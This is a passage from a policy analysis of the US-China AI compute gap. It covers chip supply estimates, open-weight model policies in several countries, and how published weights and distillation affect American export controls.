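The most detailed measurement covers a single site, Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs of the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, and three appeared to be running. From Huawei's estimated sales, they inferred that those three were filled with about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

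Each 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so the Horinger site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the world's largest. The share could be from 3 to 12 per cent, counting only the uncertainty about Horinger. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. By their figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together these would provide about 690,000 H100-equivalents, well below the roughly 1.1 million at Colossus 2 alone.

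Other comparisons give different percentages because they count different things:

| Comparison | What it counts | China's figure as a share of the other |
|---|---|---|
| China and the United States (Epoch AI) | AI computing that has ended up in each country since 2022, whoever made the chips | About 14% |
| Horinger and Colossus 2 (Cottier and Bye) | Chips at one site in each country | About 7% |
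| Huawei and Nvidia | Computing power of the chips each will produce in 2026 | Less than 4% |

The national figure comes from customs and production records, which suggest that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. This figure for China is higher than the others because China also has many Nvidia chips. The national figure matters most for limiting how widely a rival can run models, since inference can be spread over many sites. But it counts chips by location, so it leaves out any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The comparison of single sites is more relevant to the largest training runs, which are easiest to do in one place.

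Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. The gap could grow to about a hundredfold by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory by then and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

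In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that China trailed the United States in AI by six to 18 months, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Liang reportedly also put China's computing power at five per cent of America's. That figure is an executive's impression, not a count, and it could refer to all chips, the newest chips or those that laboratories can actually use. It is lower than Epoch AI's national figure but close to the other two. Liang was speaking to investors, who might be asked to pay for more chips, and so may have had a reason to overstate the shortage, but had no reason to overstate the effect of the American controls.

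### Substitutes, shortages and spending

Critics argue that the controls have created the competitor they were meant to hold back. Chinese laboratories that can't count on Nvidia have to buy from Chinese suppliers, whose products then improve. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that domestic chips had a historic opportunity to replace foreign ones, and suggested that Huawei could free China from Nvidia within a year, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that another Chinese designer, Iluvatar CoreX, has published tests in which its Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 on selected measures. Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them, according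 to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

Huawei has good chips but not enough of them. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. The controls on finished chips send buyers to Huawei, while the controls on equipment and memory limit what Huawei can sell them. For now, the shortage also helps the United States keep other countries reliant on American hardware. Critics of the controls have a stronger case about the long run, because years of guaranteed sales could fund the research that eventually ends the shortage.

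They also argue that scarcity has led Chinese laboratories to use computing power more efficiently. Z.ai says its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size. If so, the controls delay Chinese laboratories less than the difference in chips suggests. But American laboratories have far more chips and can adopt efficient methods too, especially when Chinese developers publish their models. Some of the savings came from distillation, which depends on access to American models rather than on better engineering.

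Defenders of the controls reply that the gap remains wide and could quickly narrow if Washington relaxed the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The comparison shows how weak Chinese production is, but it is a poor forecast of sales, because under the January rule Nvidia could send China that many only if it had shipped six million to customers in the United States. The Council also says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's output will be nearly 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, unless Nvidia's output grows more than sevenfold in a year.

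Neither side can attribute the whole gap to the controls, because Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Countries outside the United States and China together owned 18 per cent, although most of them were free to buy American chips for most of this period. Much of the American lead therefore comes from American spending, and China would probably be well behind even without the controls.

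Several facts nonetheless suggest that China would buy more chips without the controls. Chinese companies are paying smugglers for chips, and Huawei is turning away foreign customers, both signs of strong Chinese demand. China also has plenty of room for more chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. China therefore has over 40 per cent as much data-centre capacity as the United States but 14 per cent as much AI computing power, although the capacity count includes data centres used for other work.

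Money would still limit how many chips China could buy. Hart reports that China plans to invest $532 billion in computing over five years, or about $106 billion a year. Three million H200s at half the price of the smuggled H100 servers would cost $75 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. No published estimate separates how much of the gap comes from the controls and how much from lower spending. Hart also describes weak demand for licensed H200s, so some of the remaining shortage may come from Chinese buyers' reluctance to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

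## Governments take up open weights as national policy, 2025 and 2026

A buyer who fears losing access to American technology can do little to protect its supply of chips, but it can download an open-weight model and keep it. In 2025 and 2026, several governments based policies on this difference. China's government gave open weights its most specific support only after one company had made them famous.

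### DeepSeek's release and Beijing's response

Chinese officials favoured open-source technology long before China had leading AI models to publish. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, traces the policy back at least to the 2017 national AI plan, which promoted open-source platforms and closer links between companies and universities. Official documents still use the term "open source", although most of the models they refer to are only open-weight.

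Chinese laboratories hurried to catch up after late 2022, when Washington imposed its first chip controls and OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Many started with Llama, the open-weight models of the American company Meta. Luong counts 32 Chinese open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025, compared with 213 and 622 American ones. Open Chinese models have outnumbered closed ones since 2023. In July 2025 Chinese officials claimed 1,509 open models, which would have put China ahead of the United States, but Luong warns that some counts include modified copies of other developers' models.

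On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, published R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. The licence for DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had limited large-scale commercial use, but R1's licence let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A week later Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company had before in the history of the US stock market. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University study (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the laboratory had succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted wide attention.

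Local governments adopted DeepSeek's models quickly. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had built them into their systems, according to one report. Competitors also moved toward open weights. The head of the search company Baidu had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) find no evidence that the Chinese state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They argue that the enthusiasm abroad showed officials how open models could win influence, and so delayed any move to restrict them. They infer this from events and cite no internal documents, but the order of events supports their argument.

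### What Beijing ordered and what it paid for

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued a directive known as the "AI Plus" opinions. Most of it concerns adoption, with targets for AI devices and software agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In a short passage on open source, the council tells ministries and local governments to support open-source communities and reward people who contribute to them. It also wants universities to count such contributions towards students' course credits and academics' records. The passage does not require any company to publish a model.

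The directive also promises state funding, long-term capital and government purchasing, but for AI in general. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia proposed to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, that Beijing subsidises the use of models that are already cheap, and that the local governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. Kotasthane and colleagues add that some provinces issue vouchers covering 20 to 50 per cent of the cost of cloud computing for training.

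Of these measures, only the local open-source funds depend on openness. Cheap electricity and computing help developers of closed models just as much. The sums are also small compared with China's state-led investment in semiconductors, which Kotasthane and colleagues put at more than $150 billion since 2014. Luong calls the result "state-directed open AI", while Meinhardt and colleagues say the state mostly created favourable conditions and seldom subsidised open developers directly. The second description fits the spending better, although some developers, such as Z.ai, have state entities among their investors.

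### Why companies publish, and which ones hold back

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on 11 July and Z.ai released GLM-4.5 on 28 July. All three published their weights before the State Council issued its directive, so the directive cannot explain their decisions. The companies themselves explain those decisions mainly in terms of customers.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Its product director, Li Zixuan, said the company had learned from R1 that it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from paid access (quoted in Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Li added that publishing was a Chinese company's only way into the American market, because "people just don't accept your API", meaning access to a model on the company's own servers. An American firm that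 would never send its data to a Chinese server may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own servers.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, changed his position on publishing models as his company's prospects shifted. In March 2024 he said that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational, and that companies lagging behind might do it to cause disruption. In August 2025, after releasing Kimi K2, he described openness as partly a way to find customers. For example, a start-up could build a specialised legal assistant on K2 and serve a market that Moonshot would not have entered.

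Alibaba can afford to give models away because it sells the computing that runs them. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open source creates demand for AI and for inference. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of that growth to developers who run free Qwen models on Alibaba's paid servers. Moonshot seeks revenue more directly, through a licence for Kimi K3 that requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

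Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earned respect. Publishing also lets Chinese laboratories avoid repeating one another's work. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, adapted one of Alibaba's models into a small video-captioning model, which in late 2025 was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

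ByteDance nonetheless keeps its main Doubao models closed, as Alibaba does with Qwen 3 Max, which it sells only as a hosted service. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to publish all the weights and managers cared more about revenue from paid access. Both companies operate under the same national policy as DeepSeek, so the policy evidently lets companies choose whether to publish their weights.

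Beijing may therefore have contributed most by allowing the releases. The government can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, and some American observers expected it to. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, said in July 2026 that he was surprised Beijing still let a company publish a model as capable as Kimi K3. If officials had forbidden such releases, buyers abroad would have had far fewer alternatives to American services. Beijing's active support has probably added less, because most of the important Chinese developers already had reasons to publish.

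### The offer in Shanghai

Xi Jinping personally backed the policy on 17 July 2026, when he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which reads as a criticism of American export controls.

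His specific promises were about training and applications. Over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and give 30 countries the use of a weather-warning system. Specialists still took note of his sentence on open source. In the Stanford DigiChina forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote that people had begun to doubt whether Chinese companies could keep publishing their models, because large ones were becoming too expensive to give away and too risky to release. She took the speech to mean that Beijing was not ready to stop open releases.

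The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as an intergovernmental body outside the United Nations system and lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. SESEC, a European standards project in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that eight more countries joined soon afterwards and that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance.

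Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded to lend to developing countries, and say that WAICO's main offer is access to models. But people in non-member countries can download those models too, so members will expect something more. They may get it from an action plan that China's planning commission published on the day of Xi's speech. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan covers access to computing power as well as international open-source communities. Computing power will be the harder of the two to provide while Huawei cannot meet demand at home.

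### Washington's version

The Trump administration endorsed open models a month before China's State Council did. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. It left developers free to decide whether to release their models openly, but told federal agencies to improve access to computing power for start-ups and academics and to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models.

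Some funding followed in August 2025, when the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle to build fully open models for scientists, and Nvidia added $77 million. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate that training a single leading open-weight model in 2026 costs about $200 million, which is more than the two contributions combined.

The administration has put more effort into selling American AI abroad. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the programme that Michael Kratsios presented for the White House in New Delhi early that year. Groups of American companies will offer foreign governments complete packages of AI technology, and officials will speed up export licences. Partner countries' AI companies can contribute to the packages. A "Tech Corps" modelled on the Peace Corps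 will send volunteers to help public services use AI, and the Treasury is arranging finance through the World Bank and an American development agency.

This programme uses export licences to encourage customers to buy American, and it does not depend on open weights. Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser who supports it, says it will succeed only if American companies have a competitive open-weight or similarly cheap model to export. Sharma judged in September 2026 that American laboratories treated open models as a side project and that the export programmes were "closer to paper than practice".

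In procurement, the government has mainly acted against Chinese models. The annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, and Virginia, Texas and New York have imposed their own bans. American companies have published some substantial models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 2025 and Amazon's Ergo in December 2026. Meinhardt and colleagues found in December 2025 that 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above gpt-oss-120b on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. At the time, gpt-oss-120b was the highest-ranked American open model on the site. They caution that developers can game such rankings.

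### Countries that build on other people's technology

Most governments cannot afford to train a leading model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an existing open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million, while training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions. Many governments therefore adapt a foreign model, and even those that pay for more than adaptation usually need foreign chips.

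| Programme | What the state is doing | Model | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Reported $148 billion of AI investment at home and abroad since early 2024 | Falcon, its own open-weight family | American, on conditions that limit cooperation with China |
| European Union | InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five very large computing centres | No single official model; the French company Mistral publishes weights | Imported |
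| Singapore | A national AI programme with its own flagship language model | Built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 | Advanced American chips have needed a US licence since November 2026 |
| Malaysia | A "sovereign AI" project, announced and retracted in 2025 | DeepSeek | Huawei |

The two largest sums cover AI of every kind and pay mostly for data centres, so they do not measure what these governments spend on open models. The Emirates, the European Union and India all depend on the trade that Washington controls. India supports models for its own languages but relies on foreign chips and capital. CNAS found that about 70 per cent of projects across national programmes have at least one foreign partner, usually an American one.

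The United Arab Emirates is an example of this dependence. It has trained and published its own models, including Falcon, so nobody can switch them off. But it accepted American export conditions in return for chips and a framework for a vast data-centre campus. If an Emirati release seriously damaged American interests, Washington could withhold the next shipment of chips.

Singapore's choice of a Chinese base model does not commit it to Chinese hardware. Sharma says that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. She also notes that the leading South-East Asian projects have used both American and Chinese base models so that neither supplier can lock them in.

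Of the four, only Malaysia tried to do without American technology in both models and chips, and it withdrew its announcement within a day under American pressure. Using a freely downloadable model did not protect the project, because Malaysia needed the American government's goodwill for other reasons.

### What governments hope to gain

The most widely shared motive is to guard against losing access to models. After the June 2026 order to Anthropic, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The Chinese government has the same concern about its own institutions. Cheung and Wang point out that ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline on confidential data only if they hold the weights.

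This insurance covers only the model a country already has. Sharma argues that countries become dependent by waiting for the supplier's next release, much as they once returned to Huawei for network equipment. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting its most advanced weights, so a country that relies on Chinese models could be left with an ageing one. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the models and enough computing power to run them.

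China and the United States also want influence. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, has written that countries which adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. Zhang was not announcing official policy. The American export programme rests on a similar expectation. Either expectation may prove wrong, since a country can run a Chinese model on American chips and apply its own law to the result.

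Supporting domestic industry is another motive. Chinese officials want cheap models in factories as well as offices, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to models whose weights they can inspect. Luong argues that China's factories will produce data that improves later models, a cycle that American chip controls do little to interrupt. That is plausible for a manufacturer refining its own inspection system, but it is less clear that the wider industry will benefit. Factories may not share their data, and Luong quotes a founder of Z.ai who called China's good data "fragmented and scattered".

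Analysts disagree about whether China also favours open models because it is short of chips. Cheung and Wang believe that China, unable to match American hardware, publishes models and lets developers around the world improve them. Kotasthane and colleagues reject a narrower claim, that Chinese laboratories publish because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. Alibaba has more AI computing than any other Chinese cloud company and publishes the most, while several smaller companies with fewer chips first tried to keep their models closed. Meta, which faced no chip controls, also published its weights.

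These examples show that a company can have good reasons to publish without being short of chips. Scarcity may still be one reason among several, and ByteDance, another very large company, does not fit the pattern. Kotasthane and colleagues also argue that Chinese cloud providers have spare computing capacity, and Luong reports that data centres in the subsidised provinces ran at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. But idle machines in Gansu may be too old or too scattered for a leading laboratory, and Moonshot reportedly depends on chips it rents abroad.

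### How widely people use the models

Nobody can count the users of a model that people run on their own machines. Analysts rely on substitutes, which measure different things:

| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, August 2024 to August 2025 | Chinese developers 17.1%, American developers 15.8% | Copies of files, whether or not anyone used them |
| New modified models on Hugging Face, September 2025 | 63% started from a Chinese model | Versions that somebody chose to publish |
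| Text processed through OpenRouter | Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025 | Use through one service that connects developers to many companies' models |
| All downloads of Chinese open models to July 2026 | More than 10 billion | A state media total with no stated method |

The download shares are closer than talk of Chinese dominance suggests, and about two-thirds of downloads in that year went to models from neither group. China's lead has probably grown since. Fedasiuk reported more than 700 million downloads for Qwen in April 2026, and by August Kotasthane and colleagues reported more than a billion. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) gives the figure of 10 billion for all Chinese models. That is about ten times the total for Qwen, the most popular family, so Xinhua probably included other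 websites or other kinds of model.

Modified models are better evidence of interest, because making one takes some work. Luong counted more than 100,000 based on Qwen in March 2026. Many of these may be trivial, since the count of derivatives on Hugging Face includes versions merely compressed to run on smaller machines. The count also leaves out models that companies adapt but don't release.

OpenRouter's figures come closest to measuring use, but its customers are developers who want to switch easily between models. The figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy access directly from Anthropic or Google. Fedasiuk gives what seems to be the same result as a share of "global AI workloads", a description that is much too broad.

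How much these users set back the American aim of keeping other countries reliant depends largely on what they would have chosen otherwise. A developer who switches from Llama to Qwen was not paying for an American model, but an American seller loses a sale when a business uses Qwen instead of a hosted service it would have bought. Some of those businesses are American. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer-service chatbots because it is cheap and performs about as well as the leading American models.

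## What published weights do to the chip controls

A company that switches to a free model still needs chips to run it, whether it owns them or pays a host. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) expects this to matter less and less, arguing that open models have caught up with the best closed ones, that the cost of running them is approaching zero, and that a government holding the weights "commands the capability on its own terms". If all three claims were true, withholding chips would achieve little. Published weights do make a limited supply of chips go further in several ways, but the arithmetic shows that chips still matter much more than Grogan allows.

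### What a download saves

Anyone who downloads a model avoids the computing that went into training it. A rule of thumb gives the amount. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of training text, the computer performs about six operations per parameter, two to predict the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

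6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it reaches 40 per cent of that rate in practice, 10,000 H100s would need nearly four months to train Llama. Anyone who downloads the published weights avoids that training run, and also the experiments needed to work out how to do it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI laboratories use most of their computing for experiments, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai use much more for experiments than for final training runs.

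Running the model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, because its parameters no longer change. Llama therefore needs 810 billion operations to generate one token. Its users will have used as much computing as Meta did for training once it has generated 47 trillion tokens, three times the length of its training text.

A million people who each used 128,000 tokens a day would reach that total in a year. That is a lot of conversation, but not much for an AI agent working alone on long tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lets a model use up to 100 million tokens in one simulated cyberattack, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

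At the same 40 per cent efficiency, serving those million people would keep about 3,000 H100s busy all year. Serving a hundred million would take 300,000, with over two-fifths of the combined computing power of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026. The real number would probably be higher, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

Newer designs need far less computation. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. It performs about an eleventh of Llama's operations per token, so serving the same hundred million people would take about 28,000 H100s. This is the best support for Grogan's claim that running models is becoming cheap. But models also write more than they used to, because they reason at length before answering. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz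 notes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot's published scores for K3 all come from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than the leading American models do on similar tests.

Whether downloading a model weakens the chip controls depends on who published it. Many Chinese laboratories started from Meta's Llama, and so got the results of training done on chips that Washington would not let them buy. By 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese, and some of the benefit was going to American companies. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model, launched in March, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That saved Cursor computing and did not help China train models. A Chinese laboratory that builds on another Chinese laboratory's model also saves effort, but it is reusing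 computing that China already had.

A downloaded model also becomes outdated, and improving it takes chips, though perhaps not very many. Z.ai said that the hacking skills of GLM-5.3, its August 2026 model, emerged in post-training, the stage after the main training run, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Post-training usually takes less computing than the main run, so a developer with a modest supply of chips might be able to add valuable skills to a model it could not have trained from scratch.

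### The machines that the largest models need

Holding Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights takes ten H200s, which would have only 10 gigabytes of memory left for the conversations in progress. Operators usually buy these chips in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is two servers. Sixteen H200s have about 2.26 terabytes of memory, which leaves room for many users at once. One order of smuggled H100s sold for $50,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the server. At that price, the two H200 servers would cost $800,000.

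A ministry, a bank or an army can afford that, but most individuals can't. Sixteen H200s also have only about 2 per cent of the computing power at which the November 2026 data-centre rule applies. Chip controls therefore have little chance of stopping a government from running one copy of K3, but they can limit how many of its officials, engineers and soldiers use it at the same time.

Some harmful uses need only that one copy. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each (summarised in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). No plausible shortage of chips would prevent work on that scale.

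Smaller models need much less hardware, but they are also less capable. When DeepSeek published R1, it used R1's answers to train several smaller models, and Epoch AI compares their scores. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school pupils, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits each | Hardware with enough memory | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
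| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | Three H200s | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | One high-end gaming card | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | A phone | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model kept most of R1's ability at about a twentieth of the size, while the smallest model lost more than half of it. Compressing the models to four bits might lower their scores a little. According to Epoch AI's collection of findings, *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer chips in August 2025 matched the best models from a year or less before. People who can make do with last year's best models therefore don't need the controlled chips. The controls are mainly meant to slow the most demanding users, who still need those chips.

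Publishing weights also lets a company that is short of chips rely on chips that others own. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that releasing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's computing infrastructure. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot released them under a custom licence. An American or European host can buy Nvidia's newest chips and offer K3 to its own customers. The controls limit how many people Moonshot can serve, but not how many people outside China can use K3.

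### Copying what American computing produced

Distillation means training one model on another's output. A developer needs only the other model's answers to do this, and answers cross borders more easily than chips do. In the strict sense, distillation means copying the probability that the stronger model gives to every possible next token. Hosted services seldom reveal all of those probabilities, but anyone with the weights can calculate them.

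Distillation uses small amounts of text. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Claude's size is secret, but for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, generating 100 billion tokens would take only 0.2 per cent of the computing needed to train it.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported that federal investigators had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models, and that American firms also help supply the training data. They want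 to penalize anyone who does it.

Chinese companies harvested answers, but this does not show how much computing they saved by doing so. Epoch AI, which has tried to estimate the saving, starts from the fact that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It reasons that a technique narrows that gap only if it helps the smaller spenders more than the larger one. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, does this because only companies that are behind have a better model to copy.

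The evidence on how much distillation helps is patchy. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models let them reach a given GPQA score with several times less pre-training computing, and a given score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with at least hundreds of times less. Such a large difference between the two tests suggests that neither is a good guide to general ability. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of its training method. Users preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, which probably has several times fewer parameters, in only 56 per cent of comparisons, although GPT-5-mini does much worse on some tests.

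From such cases Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation reduces the computing a laboratory needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. A fourfold saving, for example, would shrink a tenfold computing disadvantage to two and a half times. That would seriously weaken a policy meant to slow a rival's training, but the rival would still be behind. The committees' "much" is compatible with Epoch AI's "several-fold", since a company could owe a large part of its progress to copying and remain well behind the leaders.

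Distillation has other limits. American companies can keep their best models to themselves or choose their customers. Models also learn to reason partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which takes additional computing power. And copied models tend to do better on standard tests than in practice. Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and expects it to show this gap, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is poor at building software attacks. Both are outsiders' inferences from the model's behavior.

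Research spreads between laboratories, as do models' answers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1 and guesses, speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many. But American laboratories can copy DeepSeek's methods too. Even a laboratory that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

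Open-weight policy is responsible for only part of this. Chinese developers mostly copied closed American models through ordinary hosted access, so an American ban on publishing weights would not have stopped them. But once a Chinese laboratory has copied some of Claude's abilities into its own model and published the weights, anyone can use that model to train others, and no company can stop them by closing their accounts.

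American companies are getting better at blocking distillation, which may widen Chinese models' lag, but the effect will be hard to separate from that of the new rule on rented chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites export controls, "maturing chip stacks" and the distillation crackdown together as reasons Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

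### Fitting the models to Huawei's chips

A chip stack is a processor together with the software that lets programs use it, and the software has been a large part of Nvidia's advantage. Running a model involves a long series of multiplications, which engineers speed up by writing short routines that control where each number sits in the chip's memory and when it moves. A routine tuned for one chip may run slowly on another, or not at all. Programmers have been writing such routines for CUDA, Nvidia's software, since 2007. CANN, Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips, is newer and has fewer users.

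A published model gives Huawei's engineers a fixed target. They can see which operations it uses most, tune the routines for those, and check that the model still gives the right answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made a similar check on Nvidia's chips. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI downloaded the weights, ran a compressed version on H200, B200 and B300 chips, and reproduced Z.ai's reported scores on two tests to make sure that neither the set-up nor the compression had damaged the model. Anyone porting the model to Huawei's Ascend chips can check their work against the same published scores.

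DeepSeek and Huawei are the most important pair. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has reportedly said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. That ratio best fits Nvidia's newest chips. By the figures in the November rule, one of those equals about two and a half H100s, or a little over three of Huawei's 910Cs, before allowing for Huawei's weaker software and slower connections. The ratio can't refer to older Nvidia chips, since a 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100.

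DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend chips. At four Ascend chips to one of Nvidia's newest, they would match 40,000 of the Nvidia chips, or about 100,000 H100s. That is enough to train and serve a strong model, and roughly a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. A buyer who needs four chips instead of one also needs more buildings, electricity and networking.

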